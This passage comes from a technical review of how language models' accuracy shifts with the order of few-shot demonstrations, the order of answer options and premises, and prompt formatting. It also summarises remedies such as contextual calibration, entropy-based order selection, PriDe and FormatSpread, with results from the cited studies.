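- *Majority-label bias* is a tendency to repeat the answer that occurs most often in the demonstrations. It also appears when the model writes out facts. On LAMA with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the 2.7B model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have.
- *Recency bias* is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative one, in that order, the model labeled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. Recency had outweighed the majority.
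- *Common-token bias* is a preference for words that are frequent in the training text. On a dataset of encyclopedia entries with 14 equally common categories, GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

Of the three, only recency bias depends directly on order, since reshuffling a prompt doesn't change how many times each label appears. But it can't be the full explanation. If it were, the same label sequences should do well or badly on every model, and Lu and colleagues found no such pattern. In the example with the Disney sequel, recency bias should also have hurt both orders, by pulling answers towards "positive" in one and "negative" in the other, but only one of them failed. Perhaps the model was already biased towards "negative" for other reasons, so that ending on a positive review cancelled that bias and ending on a negative review added to it. This would also fit the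 differences between models, since each may start with a different bias.

A more basic explanation is that autoregressive models process each token using only the tokens before it. The model reads the first demonstration without any information from the others, and the last with information from all of them, so changing the order changes its internal representation of every demonstration that moves. In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared autoregressive models with prefix language models, which read the whole prompt in both directions before they start to answer. They found that the autoregressive models were more sensitive to order, and they attribute the difference to the restriction to earlier tokens.

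### Contextual calibration

If a bad order mostly shifts the probabilities towards one label, it should be possible to measure and remove the shift. Zhao and colleagues do this by keeping the demonstrations and replacing the test review with an input with no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give "positive" and "negative" the same probability. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%.

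Their method, contextual calibration, divides the probability of each label by the probability that the same label received for the content-free input. Suppose "N/A" produces 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and a real review produces 0.6 and 0.4. Then

$$\frac{0.6}{0.7} \approx 0.857 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 1.333$$

The results, scaled to add up to 1, are about 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from positive to negative. With two labels, calibration is the same as moving the cut-off. Here, a review now counts as positive only if its original probability of being positive is above 0.7.

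Calibration requires no labeled data beyond the demonstrations. On SST-2 with four demonstrations, it raised the 2.7B model's accuracy from 59.1% to 79.9%, and the largest gain on any task was 30 points. In most cases, it also reduced the deviation across five random sets of demonstrations. For the 175B model on a dataset of news topics, the deviation fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. But each set was tested in only one arbitrary order, so these figures do not measure how much calibration reduces the effect of order.

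Lu and colleagues ran that test on the 1.5B GPT-2, using prompts with two demonstrations. Calibration raised accuracy substantially, but accuracy still varied widely between orders. One likely reason is that a new cut-off only corrects a shift that affects all reviews equally. If an order also changes which reviews the model rates as more positive than others, no cut-off can correct that.

The estimate of the shift can also be wrong, because it depends on which content-free input the researcher picks. In a test with one demonstration, the uncalibrated model scored 66.5% on SST-2. Calibration raised the score to 69.1% with the input "the", 74.2% with "N/A", and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs to reduce this dependence.

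### Picking an order without labeled data

A few hundred labeled examples would be enough to test all 24 orders and keep the best one. But few-shot prompting is mainly useful when that many examples aren't available, so Lu and colleagues looked for a way to recognize a good order without them.

First they have the model generate its own test inputs. After four labeled reviews, a model tends to write a fifth, so they have it continue each of the 24 orders, at a high temperature to get varied text. They pool the generated reviews into a probing set and throw away the labels, which may be wrong. Some of the reviews are odd ("the only real film on our watch lists"), but they only need to roughly resemble the real inputs.

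Next they run every order on the probing set and score it with one of two measures. Global entropy, or GlobalE, checks whether the predictions have collapsed onto one label. If $p_m^v$ is the share of probing inputs that receive label v under order m, then

$$\text{GlobalE}_m = -\sum_v p_m^v \log p_m^v$$

Suppose the probing set has ten reviews. If an order makes the model label all ten positive, GlobalE is 0. If the model labels nine positive and one negative, GlobalE is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). An even split gives ln 2, or 0.693, the maximum for two labels. The method selects orders with high scores, so of these three it would select the order that gives the even split.

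Local entropy, or LocalE, looks at confidence on each input instead. It takes the entropy of the label probabilities for every probing input i and averages over the probing set D:

$$\text{LocalE}_m = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\sum_v -p_{i,m}^v \log p_{i,m}^v$$

An order that produces probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for every review scores 0.056, and one that produces 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.611. The method again selects the order with the higher score, on the assumption that a model that is almost certain about every input is probably not distinguishing between them.

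Keeping only the four orders ranked best by GlobalE raised accuracy by an average of 13% compared with using all orders, and LocalE raised it by 9.6%. These gains are relative, so 13% would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 68%. On SST-2, GlobalE raised the 1.5B GPT-2's accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%, while using two of the four demonstrations as a labeled test set to choose the order gave only 71.4%. Most of the average gain comes from small models. For the 175B GPT-3, mean accuracy over the eleven datasets rose only from 80.6% to 81.7%.

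Neither score measures accuracy. A prompt that made the model answer at random would get nearly the maximum GlobalE, and so would one that made it swap the two labels every time. The method works because badly ordered prompts usually fail by making the model give nearly every input the same label.

GlobalE can also mislead when the true labels are unbalanced. If nine out of ten inputs are positive, a perfect prompt scores 0.325. A prompt that splits its answers evenly scores 0.693, so GlobalE ranks it higher, although it must get at least four of the ten wrong. Lu and colleagues list three of their datasets as unbalanced. On one of them, TREC (sorting questions by type), choosing orders by GlobalE lowered the accuracy of the smallest GPT-2 from 49.2% to 46.1%. But across all three datasets and six models, GlobalE lowered accuracy in only two of 18 cases. The imbalance in these datasets may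 be too mild to cause much harm, so the results are weak evidence about tasks such as fraud detection, where nearly all cases belong to one class.

Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, retested both scores on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer open model from Alibaba, and found almost no benefit across five classification datasets. With four demonstrations, the baseline averaged 71.24%, GlobalE 71.15% and LocalE 72.19%. The differences were just as small with 32 demonstrations. Both scores also require a fixed list of possible labels, so they do not work for tasks such as arithmetic, where the answer can be any number.

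Batorski and Swoboda's own method uses labeled data. It gives each demonstration a score θ and fills the positions from first to last, choosing among the remaining demonstrations with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$. It tests a batch of these orders on labeled examples, then adjusts the scores to make the best orders more likely. Its best average was 73.68% with four demonstrations, and one version reached 76.93% with 32, compared with 74.25% for the baseline. So order still mattered for this model, but the entropy scores were a poor way to find good orders.

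### Ordering compared with selection

Most work on few-shot prompts has focused on which solved examples to include, on the assumption that their order matters less. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 nano, a small version of GPT-5.

For each dataset, Li and colleagues drew ten sets of demonstrations and tested each set in ten different orders on the same 500 test questions. To make the orders comparable across sets, they first sorted every set by label and then alphabetically, and applied the same ten reshufflings to each sorted set. This gives a table of 100 accuracies, with a row for each set and a column for each order. The standard deviation along a row measures sensitivity to order, and the standard deviation down a column measures sensitivity to the selection of demonstrations.

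Averaged over all models and seven datasets, the deviation was 1.97 points for order and 2.25 for selection, a difference of only about 14%. The gap was smaller for classification (9%) and larger for math problems with written answers (46%). For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than selection (2.34 points against 1.98), mainly because of two classification datasets. On grade-school math, the model's deviation for order was only about one point.

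These effects are much smaller than the swings of 30 or 40 points in 2021, and some of them may be due to chance. If any two orders disagree on 10% of the 500 questions, chance alone would give the accuracies a standard deviation of about one point. The same noise would affect the figure for selection and push the ratio of the two figures towards 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviations are 1.19 points for order and 1.55 for selection, a ratio of 1.3. Removing one point of noise from each (by subtracting variances) would raise the ratio to about 1.8. The 10% is only an assumption, but the claim that order and selection matter almost equally depends on the true figure.

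The design probably also makes selection look less important by excluding unbalanced sets of demonstrations. The number of demonstrations was always twice the number of labels, apparently two for each label. A careless selection could contain seven positive reviews and one negative one, and majority-label bias would then make the predictions worse.

In a few cases, order still made a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 32.6% accuracy on encyclopedia entries over 128 random orders. Picking the order with the best accuracy on 1,000 separate labeled questions raised this to 63.7%, close to the 64.3% that the best order in hindsight achieved. The same procedure raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on this dataset from 77.4% to 79.5%. Li and colleagues found that about 250 labeled questions were enough to choose a good order.

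They also report that good orders do not transfer between datasets. The best order for one set of math problems did no better than an average order on another. This is a weak test of transfer, because only a rule such as "put the third example in alphabetical order first" carried over, and there is little reason to expect such a rule to help with different examples.

### Prompts with many demonstrations

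Newer models accept much longer prompts, which can hold hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that shuffling the demonstrations matters less in such prompts than in short ones, but that grouping examples by label lowered performance. A random order is therefore fairly safe in a long prompt, but a list exported from a spreadsheet sorted by category may not be.

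Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, argue that this stability does not extend to demonstrations with worked solutions, such as step-by-step answers to math problems. They shuffled the same demonstrations five times and report that the deviation in accuracy grows as the number of demonstrations increases. Their own repeat of the experiment on a new sample of demonstrations gives mixed results:

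| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The deviation grows steadily only for the first model, and for the last it is slightly lower with 128 examples than with 16. A standard deviation computed from five orders is also a rough estimate. It is safer to conclude that adding worked solutions does not reliably remove the effect of order.

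They also propose a way to order worked solutions. An embedding model turns each demonstration into a vector, so an ordered list becomes a path through the vector space, and their method looks for a path without sharp turns. This is meant to make each example lead gradually to the next, as in a textbook. To test the method, they also arranged the same demonstrations in a second order, which still kept similar examples close together but made the turns as sharp as possible.

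Chung and colleagues included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in this test, which provides evidence about stronger models. On geometry problems with 16 demonstrations, GPT-5.2 scored 80.37% with the smooth order and 72.65% with the sharp one. The gap shrank as the prompt grew, to 4.4 points with 32 demonstrations and about half a point with 64 or 128. On number theory, the smooth order led by about two to three points at every prompt length.

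A gap of nearly eight points is large for a model of this kind, but the two orders were built to differ as much as possible in this respect. Shuffling the examples at random would probably produce a smaller gap. Chung and colleagues also give a single score for each order and generally used the model providers' default settings, so sampling noise may account for some of the gap.

Reordering the demonstrations can change individual answers even when it hardly affects average accuracy. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measured how strongly a model favors an answer after twelve demonstrations, in units of log-probability. Reordering them left the average unchanged, but for half of the prompts the value moved by more than one nat, enough to change the odds of an answer by a factor of about 2.7. The paper traces this to two groups of model components, "readers" that pull the model towards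 some positions in the prompt and "brakes" that counteract that pull. With twelve demonstrations, the two effects roughly cancel on average, but not for every prompt.

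## The order of answer options and of premises

Other experiments change the order of parts of the question itself, rather than the order of the demonstrations. They mainly rearrange multiple-choice options and the premises of an argument, whose order should not matter logically.

### The best and worst order of the options

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions with three to five options each. They compared accuracy in the original order with the worst and best accuracy that reordering could produce, using the known answers to pick the orders. The table gives accuracy in percent:

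| Questions | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, original | InstructGPT, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 84.3 | 71.7–94.6 | 72.3 | 48.3–91.4 |
| Logical deduction | 92.3 | 84.2–97.3 | 64.0 | 24.6–98.7 |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0 | 27.0–80.0 | 33.0 | 2.0–72.0 |
| School chemistry | 71.9 | 48.3–90.1 | 44.8 | 16.3–82.8 |
| Law | 66.1 | 53.4–78.2 | 48.6 | 23.7–74.3 |

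The gaps between best and worst accuracy run from 13 to 74 points, but no single shuffle of a whole test would move accuracy that far. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka apparently picked the best and worst order separately for each question, so the gap is roughly the share of questions that some reordering can switch between right and wrong. A model that always answered "A" would score 0% with the worst orders and 100% with the best, but if four options were shuffled randomly, it would score about 25%.

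The worst figure is still informative because it approximates the share of questions that a model gets right in every order. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) calls this share worst-case accuracy. To save computation, it tests only as many orders as there are options, with each option appearing once in each position. Testing only a sample of orders can miss failures and make a model look more stable than it is. In *Maya a1* (2026), two random orders exposed 56% of the unstable five-option questions, and four exposed 92%. These shares are probably too high, because they were measured against only five of the 120 possible orders.

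Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that order matters when a model is uncertain between two or three plausible options and its preference for certain positions decides the answer. In one question where the answer changed with the order, the model had to say what most items in shops are even when on sale, and the options included both "overpriced" and "expensive". The gap also correlates with the error rate across benchmarks. *Maya a1* has a similar result, with 41.6% accuracy on questions whose answer changed with the order and 78.6% on the rest. Part of that difference is automatic, because a model that changes its answer to a question cannot be right in every order.

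### Letters or positions

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer in MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, to the same position. Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with every answer at A and 41.2% with every answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 60.9% (at D) to 74.2% (at C). With the answers at A, Llama-30B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by three points, although it trailed by 14 on the original test.

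A model could favor option A because it tends to produce the letter "A" or because it favors whichever option comes first. To separate these causes, Zheng and colleagues either shuffled the letters, so that "A" could label any position, or removed them and had the model choose among the option texts. They measured bias by comparing recall across letters. Recall for A is the share of questions with correct answer A that the model gets right. An unbiased model should have about the same recall for every letter.

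For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of the four recalls was 5.5 points by default, 5.1 with the letters shuffled across positions, and 1.0 without letters. Because the bias mostly disappeared only when the letters were removed, Zheng and colleagues concluded that a preference for certain letters is the main cause. They criticized Pezeshkpour and Hruschka for attributing the effect to position without testing letters separately.

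Removing the letters, however, also changes how the model answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the whole option, and for the open models Zheng and colleagues compared the likelihoods of the option texts instead of the letters. Some of the reduction may come from this change in scoring. Results also varied across their 20 models. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B kept a pronounced position bias without letters, and the imbalance on MMLU grew slightly for two Llama 2 models. In their standard tests with letters, Zheng and colleagues graded only the first token of the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that such tests do not show whether a model's written answers are also sensitive.

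### Averaging over orders and PriDe

One remedy is to ask the question in every possible order and average the probability of each option's content o:

$$\bar{P}(o) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} P(o \mid \pi)$$

The sum over all orders contains the same terms whatever order the options start in, so the result cannot depend on that order. But this requires 24 model calls for four options and 120 for five. Using only the n rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC for four options) requires n calls and puts each option under each letter once. This balances letters and positions but guarantees the same result only for starting orders that are rotations of one another.

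Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction called PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation). It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's bias towards that letter multiplied by its support for the content behind it. Suppose a model must name the capital of Australia and gives these probabilities under the three rotations:

| Options A, B, C | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Answer |
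|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra | 0.484 | 0.194 | 0.323 | Sydney |
| Melbourne, Canberra, Sydney | 0.323 | 0.484 | 0.194 | Canberra |
| Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | Canberra |

Averaging each city's probabilities gives Canberra 0.49, Sydney 0.30 and Melbourne 0.21, so Canberra, the correct answer, ranks first even though the original order produced the wrong answer. To find the letter bias, PriDe takes the geometric mean of each column. Every city appears once in every column, so the cities contribute the same factor to all three means, which are 0.469, 0.281 and 0.187. Dividing the means by their sum cancels that factor and gives a bias of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

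PriDe averages such estimates over a small sample of questions and uses one call for each remaining question. If the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.42, 0.28 and 0.30 on a new question, dividing by the bias gives 0.84, 0.93 and 1.50, and the answer changes from A to C. If the sample is 5% of a four-option test, the method takes 1.15 calls per question on average, compared with four for rotation. The division is the same as in contextual calibration, except that the estimate comes from real questions.

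PriDe depends on the letter bias being similar across questions. Zheng and colleagues found that estimates of the bias carried over reasonably well between subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects differed a lot. PriDe also needs the model's answer probabilities, which GPT-3.5 Turbo did not provide, so Zheng and colleagues approximated them by sampling 100 answers.

A majority vote over several orders requires only the model's answers. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that voting over ten random orders raised InstructGPT's accuracy on logical deduction from 64% to 72%. GPT-4 gained at most two points on any benchmark. Voting and averaging can cancel a preference for a position in the list, but neither corrects an error the model makes in every order.

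A correction can also improve one measure and worsen another. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compared ways of putting multiple-choice questions to four models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For Qwen2.5-7B on a set of science questions, one method raised accuracy but made recall less even across answer positions. There was no clear change in how often answers flipped.

Position also matters when a model picks the better of two answers, as in many automatic evaluations. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier findings that GPT-4 tends to pick the answer shown first, and note that the label "Assistant 1" could be responsible instead of the position. With two answers, averaging over both orders takes only two calls. An evaluator can also count the result as a tie if the chosen answer changes with the order.

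### Premises out of proof order

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built logic problems from nonsense words. Each problem has facts ("Alice is kone"), rules ("If jag and kone, then thoxe") and a conclusion that follows from them. The model must write a proof, which counts as correct only if every step is valid. They then changed only the order of the rules.

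In the forward order, the rules appear in the sequence in which the proof uses them. Chen and colleagues graded other orders by Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of rules in proof order minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. For three rules in the order 1, 3, 2, two pairs are in order and one is reversed, so τ is 1/3. The table shows the percentage of correct proofs for problems that need 12 rules:

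| Model | Forward (τ = 1) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | Backward (τ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best with the rules in forward order, but they differed on the other orders. PaLM 2-L did worst with the backward order, while GPT-4 Turbo generally did better with it than with shuffled rules. Problem length also mattered, as GPT-4 Turbo scored about 99% in any order when there were only four rules.

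The most common error was asserting a fact that the problem neither stated nor implied. The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule did not apply yet, they sometimes invented the fact it required. PaLM 2-L did this in 8.5% of forward problems and 30% of backward ones.

This tendency suggests that the forward order is not a neutral baseline. A model that simply works down the list will find the proof, so part of the drop comes from losing a hint about the solution. Comparing two random orders would avoid this problem.

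Chen and colleagues found smaller drops on R-GSM, a set of 220 grade-school math problems with reordered sentences. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical reordering, because Chen and colleagues looked for new orders partly by trying alternatives until a model failed.

Some of the rewritten stories are also harder for people to follow. In one, Thomas withdraws 50 bills and spends half of the "remaining" bills after getting home. The reader learns only just before the final question that he lost ten on the way. A model subtracted the ten at the end and answered 290 instead of 240. The facts determine the answer in either version, but the order of sentences in a story normally indicates the order of events, unlike in a list of logical rules.

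### Why the order changes the model's internal state

Reordering premises or options, like reordering demonstrations, changes the internal states of an autoregressive model because it processes text from left to right. If a prompt lists "If A then B" before "If B then C", the state at the second rule can already link A to C. In the reverse order, the model processes "If B then C" without any information about A and never revises that state, so it has to make the link while processing the other rule or writing the answer. Similarly, the model processes option A before it has any information about the other options.

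Reading in one direction only partly explains the effect of order. Language models usually also encode the position of each token, so even a model that reads in both directions can distinguish two orders. In *Maya a1*, the answers of a non-autoregressive model still changed with the order of the options on some questions.

*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) suggests that a model can solve reordered problems without representing them identically. Tao tested 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on problems such as finding G(F(3)) from a list that includes F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2. Each problem appeared in 50 orders. Tao measured how far apart the models' average internal states for different orders were, relative to the variation among problems in the same order. The more accurate models separated the orders more clearly, with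 rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.86 across three versions of the task. This correlation doesn't show that the separation improves accuracy, and for the version with the longest chains it became inconclusive once Tao controlled for model size.

### Newer models

Later studies also found order effects, but not always in the same direction. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested arguments from generalizations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". On one type of argument, GPT-4o models did better when the premise about the particular case came first, while GPT-4 Turbo models did worse. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises made most of the models significantly less likely to commit fallacies typical of people.

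Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of order. They described a line of people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of four GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models by at most 1.4 points. Both versions were in random order, so neither gave the hint that Chen and colleagues' forward order does. The task is also easier, because one statement about someone at the end of the line is enough to answer.

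They tested GPT-5.4 at several levels of reasoning effort, but here they reshuffled the statements and also reworded some of them ("Bob is behind Amy"). Without reasoning, the model gave the same answer to both versions in 79.2% of pairs. At high effort, agreement rose to 99.4% for lines of up to 1,024 people, so order probably had little effect there. Agreement was only 67.0% in a separate test with 2,048 people, but that test also presented the problems differently, so length may not be the only cause.

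In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested whether the position of evidence affects the judgments of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both at high reasoning effort. The models read ten experimental results and stated the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, for example that a drug lowers a gene's activity in a certain type of cell. One result strongly supported the hypothesis, and the other nine were neutral. Igoe and colleagues placed the supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth and kept the neutral ones in the same order.

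They compared the stated probability when the strong result came first with the average for the three later positions, in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds). The difference was −0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval −0.29 to 0.23) and −0.27 for Claude Opus 5 (−0.37 to −0.18). Claude Opus 5 thus gave more weight to later evidence, but the effect was small, though measurable, and would turn a probability of 50% into about 48.5%. The open model Qwen3 gave more weight to earlier evidence, by 0.69 decibans without reasoning and 0.20 with it.

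These are the strongest models tested for position effects here, and their shifts are tiny. However, the test measures the probabilities the models state, not whether their answers change from right to wrong. Larger shifts in opposite directions on individual hypotheses could also cancel out in the averages.

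## Separators, capitals and spacing

Reordering premises can make a problem harder for people too, but changing "Answer:" to "ANSWER -" should make no difference to anyone. Formatting is therefore a cleaner test of whether a model responds to features that carry no information. The most quoted result from the best-known experiment of this kind, by Sclar and colleagues, is a difference of 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats, but the typical difference was about a tenth of that.

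### A grammar for equivalent formats

To vary the format without changing the meaning, Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, a set of rules for assembling templates from parts. One template it can produce is "Passage: {text} || Answer: {text}", where {text} marks the places for the passage and the answer. The grammar divides it as follows:

| Part | In this format | Other permitted values |
|---|---|---|
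| Descriptor | "Passage" and "Answer" | none |
| Casing | initial capital | PASSAGE, passage |
| Separator, between descriptor and text | colon and space | dash, double colon, tab, line break |
| Spacing, between the two fields | two vertical bars | comma, line break, semicolon and line break |

Other choices give "PASSAGE - {text}, ANSWER - {text}" and hundreds of other formats. Two formats count as equivalent only if they have the same descriptors in the same arrangement, so the grammar never replaces "Passage" with "Text". In multiple-choice tasks, the grammar also varies the option labels (A, 1 or i) and the brackets around them. If the instruction mentions "A or B", that text changes to match.

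Further rules exclude layouts that few people would write, such as a line break after each descriptor when both fields share a line. Some odd formats remain, including ones with double colons, which are rare in ordinary prompts, and ones that put a semicolon after a passage ending in a full stop. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found large differences among the more natural formats.

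### Searching for the best and worst format

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 model runs per task. FormatSpread, the paper's search procedure, looks for the best and worst formats with far fewer runs. It treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, using most of its runs on formats that could still be the best or the worst.

The method, Thompson sampling, keeps a Beta(α, β) distribution over each format's possible accuracy, in which α works like a count of right answers and β like a count of wrong ones. The starting values are β = 5 and α = 5x/(1 − x), where x is the accuracy of the task's original format. If x is 60%, every format starts at Beta(7.5, 5), which has a mean of 60%.

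In each round, the procedure draws one random accuracy from each format's distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. If a format gets 15 of 20 right, its distribution becomes Beta(22.5, 10), with a mean of 69%. Suppose another format gets only 8 of 20 right, so its distribution becomes Beta(15.5, 17), with a mean of 48%. The weaker format will now rarely produce the highest draw, so it gets few further tests. Halfway through the budget, the procedure switches to testing the format with the lowest draw and keeps all the counts it has collected.

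With 320 formats and 51,200 runs, Thompson sampling estimated the spread to within one point of its true value. Testing every format on the same number of questions came within four points. Upper confidence bounds, another standard bandit method, was off by 11 points.

### The maximum and the median

Sclar and colleagues used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple choice, and the others asked the model to sort texts into a few categories. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of the open model Falcon-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They kept the selection and order of the demonstrations fixed so that only the format varied.

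The main results use likelihood scoring. GPT-3.5 did not give access to all its probabilities, so its written answers had to match the correct label exactly. The table gives spreads in accuracy points:

| Models | Formats per task | Scoring | Median | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 and Falcon | 10 | likelihood | 7.5 | about 10 | 76 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 320 | likelihood | 17.1 | 22.1 | 87.6 |
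| GPT-3.5 | 320 | exact matching | 6.4 | 11.0 | 56.2 |

The 76 points come from one task and one model, LLaMA-2-13B. When ten formats were compared, the spread was 7.5 points or less in half of the cases, and with 1,000 questions per task, chance alone could produce a gap of about three points. On a fifth of the tasks, however, the spread was at least 15 points for LLaMA-2 in every setting.

LLaMA-2-70B's spread of 17.1 points covers 320 formats instead of ten, so it does not show that the largest model was the most sensitive. GPT-3.5's median is close to that of the small open models, but it was tested on 32 times as many formats with stricter scoring, so it was probably a good deal less sensitive than they were.

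Across 500 formats, the standard deviation of LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy was about four points on the median task, so a format picked at random would usually give an accuracy within a few points of the average.

In the most extreme cases, the model seems to stop distinguishing between the possible answers. In one task, the model reads a short passage and names the kind of stereotype it concerns (gender, profession, race or religion). Accuracy was 4.3% with the descriptors "passage:" and "answer:", but 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing among four categories would give 25%, so 4.3% suggests that the model kept naming a category that is rarely correct, much as badly ordered demonstrations made GPT-2 give nearly every review the same label. On the same task, GPT-3.5's best and worst formats differed by only five points.

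On the stereotype task, whether colons helped or hurt depended on how Sclar and colleagues graded the answers. Under exact matching, the version with colons scored 61.2% and the version without them scored 33.2%.

Exact matching also produced larger spreads, with medians between 12 and 28 points depending on the model. The models often gave none of the valid answers. For Falcon, the correlation between a format's accuracy and its share of valid answers was above 0.93, so most of the variation came from whether the model answered in the expected form. For LLaMA-2, the correlation was between 0.64 and 0.76. Hua and colleagues argue more broadly that rigid scoring causes much of the sensitivity reported in the literature.

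### The effect of a single edit

Most edits to a single part of the format changed accuracy by less than five points. Under likelihood scoring, 11% of them changed it by at least that much, and under exact matching 24% did. Removing the space after a double colon raised accuracy on one task from 41.8% to 61.6%. On another task, writing "comment" and "answer" in lowercase instead of capitals raised it from 61.4% to 71.4%.

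Such results do not support advice like "avoid capitals". Sclar and colleagues tested 500 formats on each of 31 tasks and compared the accuracies of all formats that shared a feature. The choice of separator alone made a clear difference on 22% of the tasks, and the style of numbering alone on 10%. The numbering result fits the preference for certain option letters that Zheng and colleagues found. Casing alone never made a clear difference, so its effect in the comment task must depend on the rest of the format.

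It is hard to improve a prompt format step by step. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and checked how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice. If the three accuracies were in random order, this would happen one third of the time. It happened in 32.4% of cases for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. Each accuracy came from only 250 questions, and the resulting noise also pushes these figures towards one third, but there is no sign that formats one edit away from a good one tend to be good too.

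A prompt's format detectably changes the model's internal state, even though its effect on accuracy is unpredictable. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten formats a prompt used from LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before it answered, and the classifier was at least 98% accurate on every task. Tasks also tended to have larger accuracy spreads when their formats were easier to distinguish using a very compressed version of that state (the correlation was 0.42 with one demonstration and 0.56 with five).

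### Reversed rankings

If a poor format lowered every model's score by the same amount, comparisons between models would still hold. Sclar and colleagues tested this by taking cases in which one model beat another by at least two points under one format and counting how often it lost by at least two points under a different format. This happened 14.1% of the time for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 14.0% of the time for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B.

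In 76% of the reversals between the two LLaMA-2 models, both results were statistically significant. For LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, the share was 47%. In such cases, two researchers using different formats could have published opposite conclusions about which model was better.

The reversals happen because a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the same format was better in just 61% of pairs. Many formats have nearly equal accuracy, so their order is partly noise, and agreement on differences that matter is somewhat higher than these figures.

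Each reversal concerns a single task. Rankings would reverse less often on a leaderboard that averages over dozens of tasks, each with its own format, because the advantages that formats give to particular models would partly cancel. This does not happen if every task uses the same formatting choice.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested 30 characters as the separator between demonstrations on MMLU. Depending on the character, scores varied by up to 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, enough to put any of the models they compared in first place. Scores for Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, still varied by up to 16.1 points.

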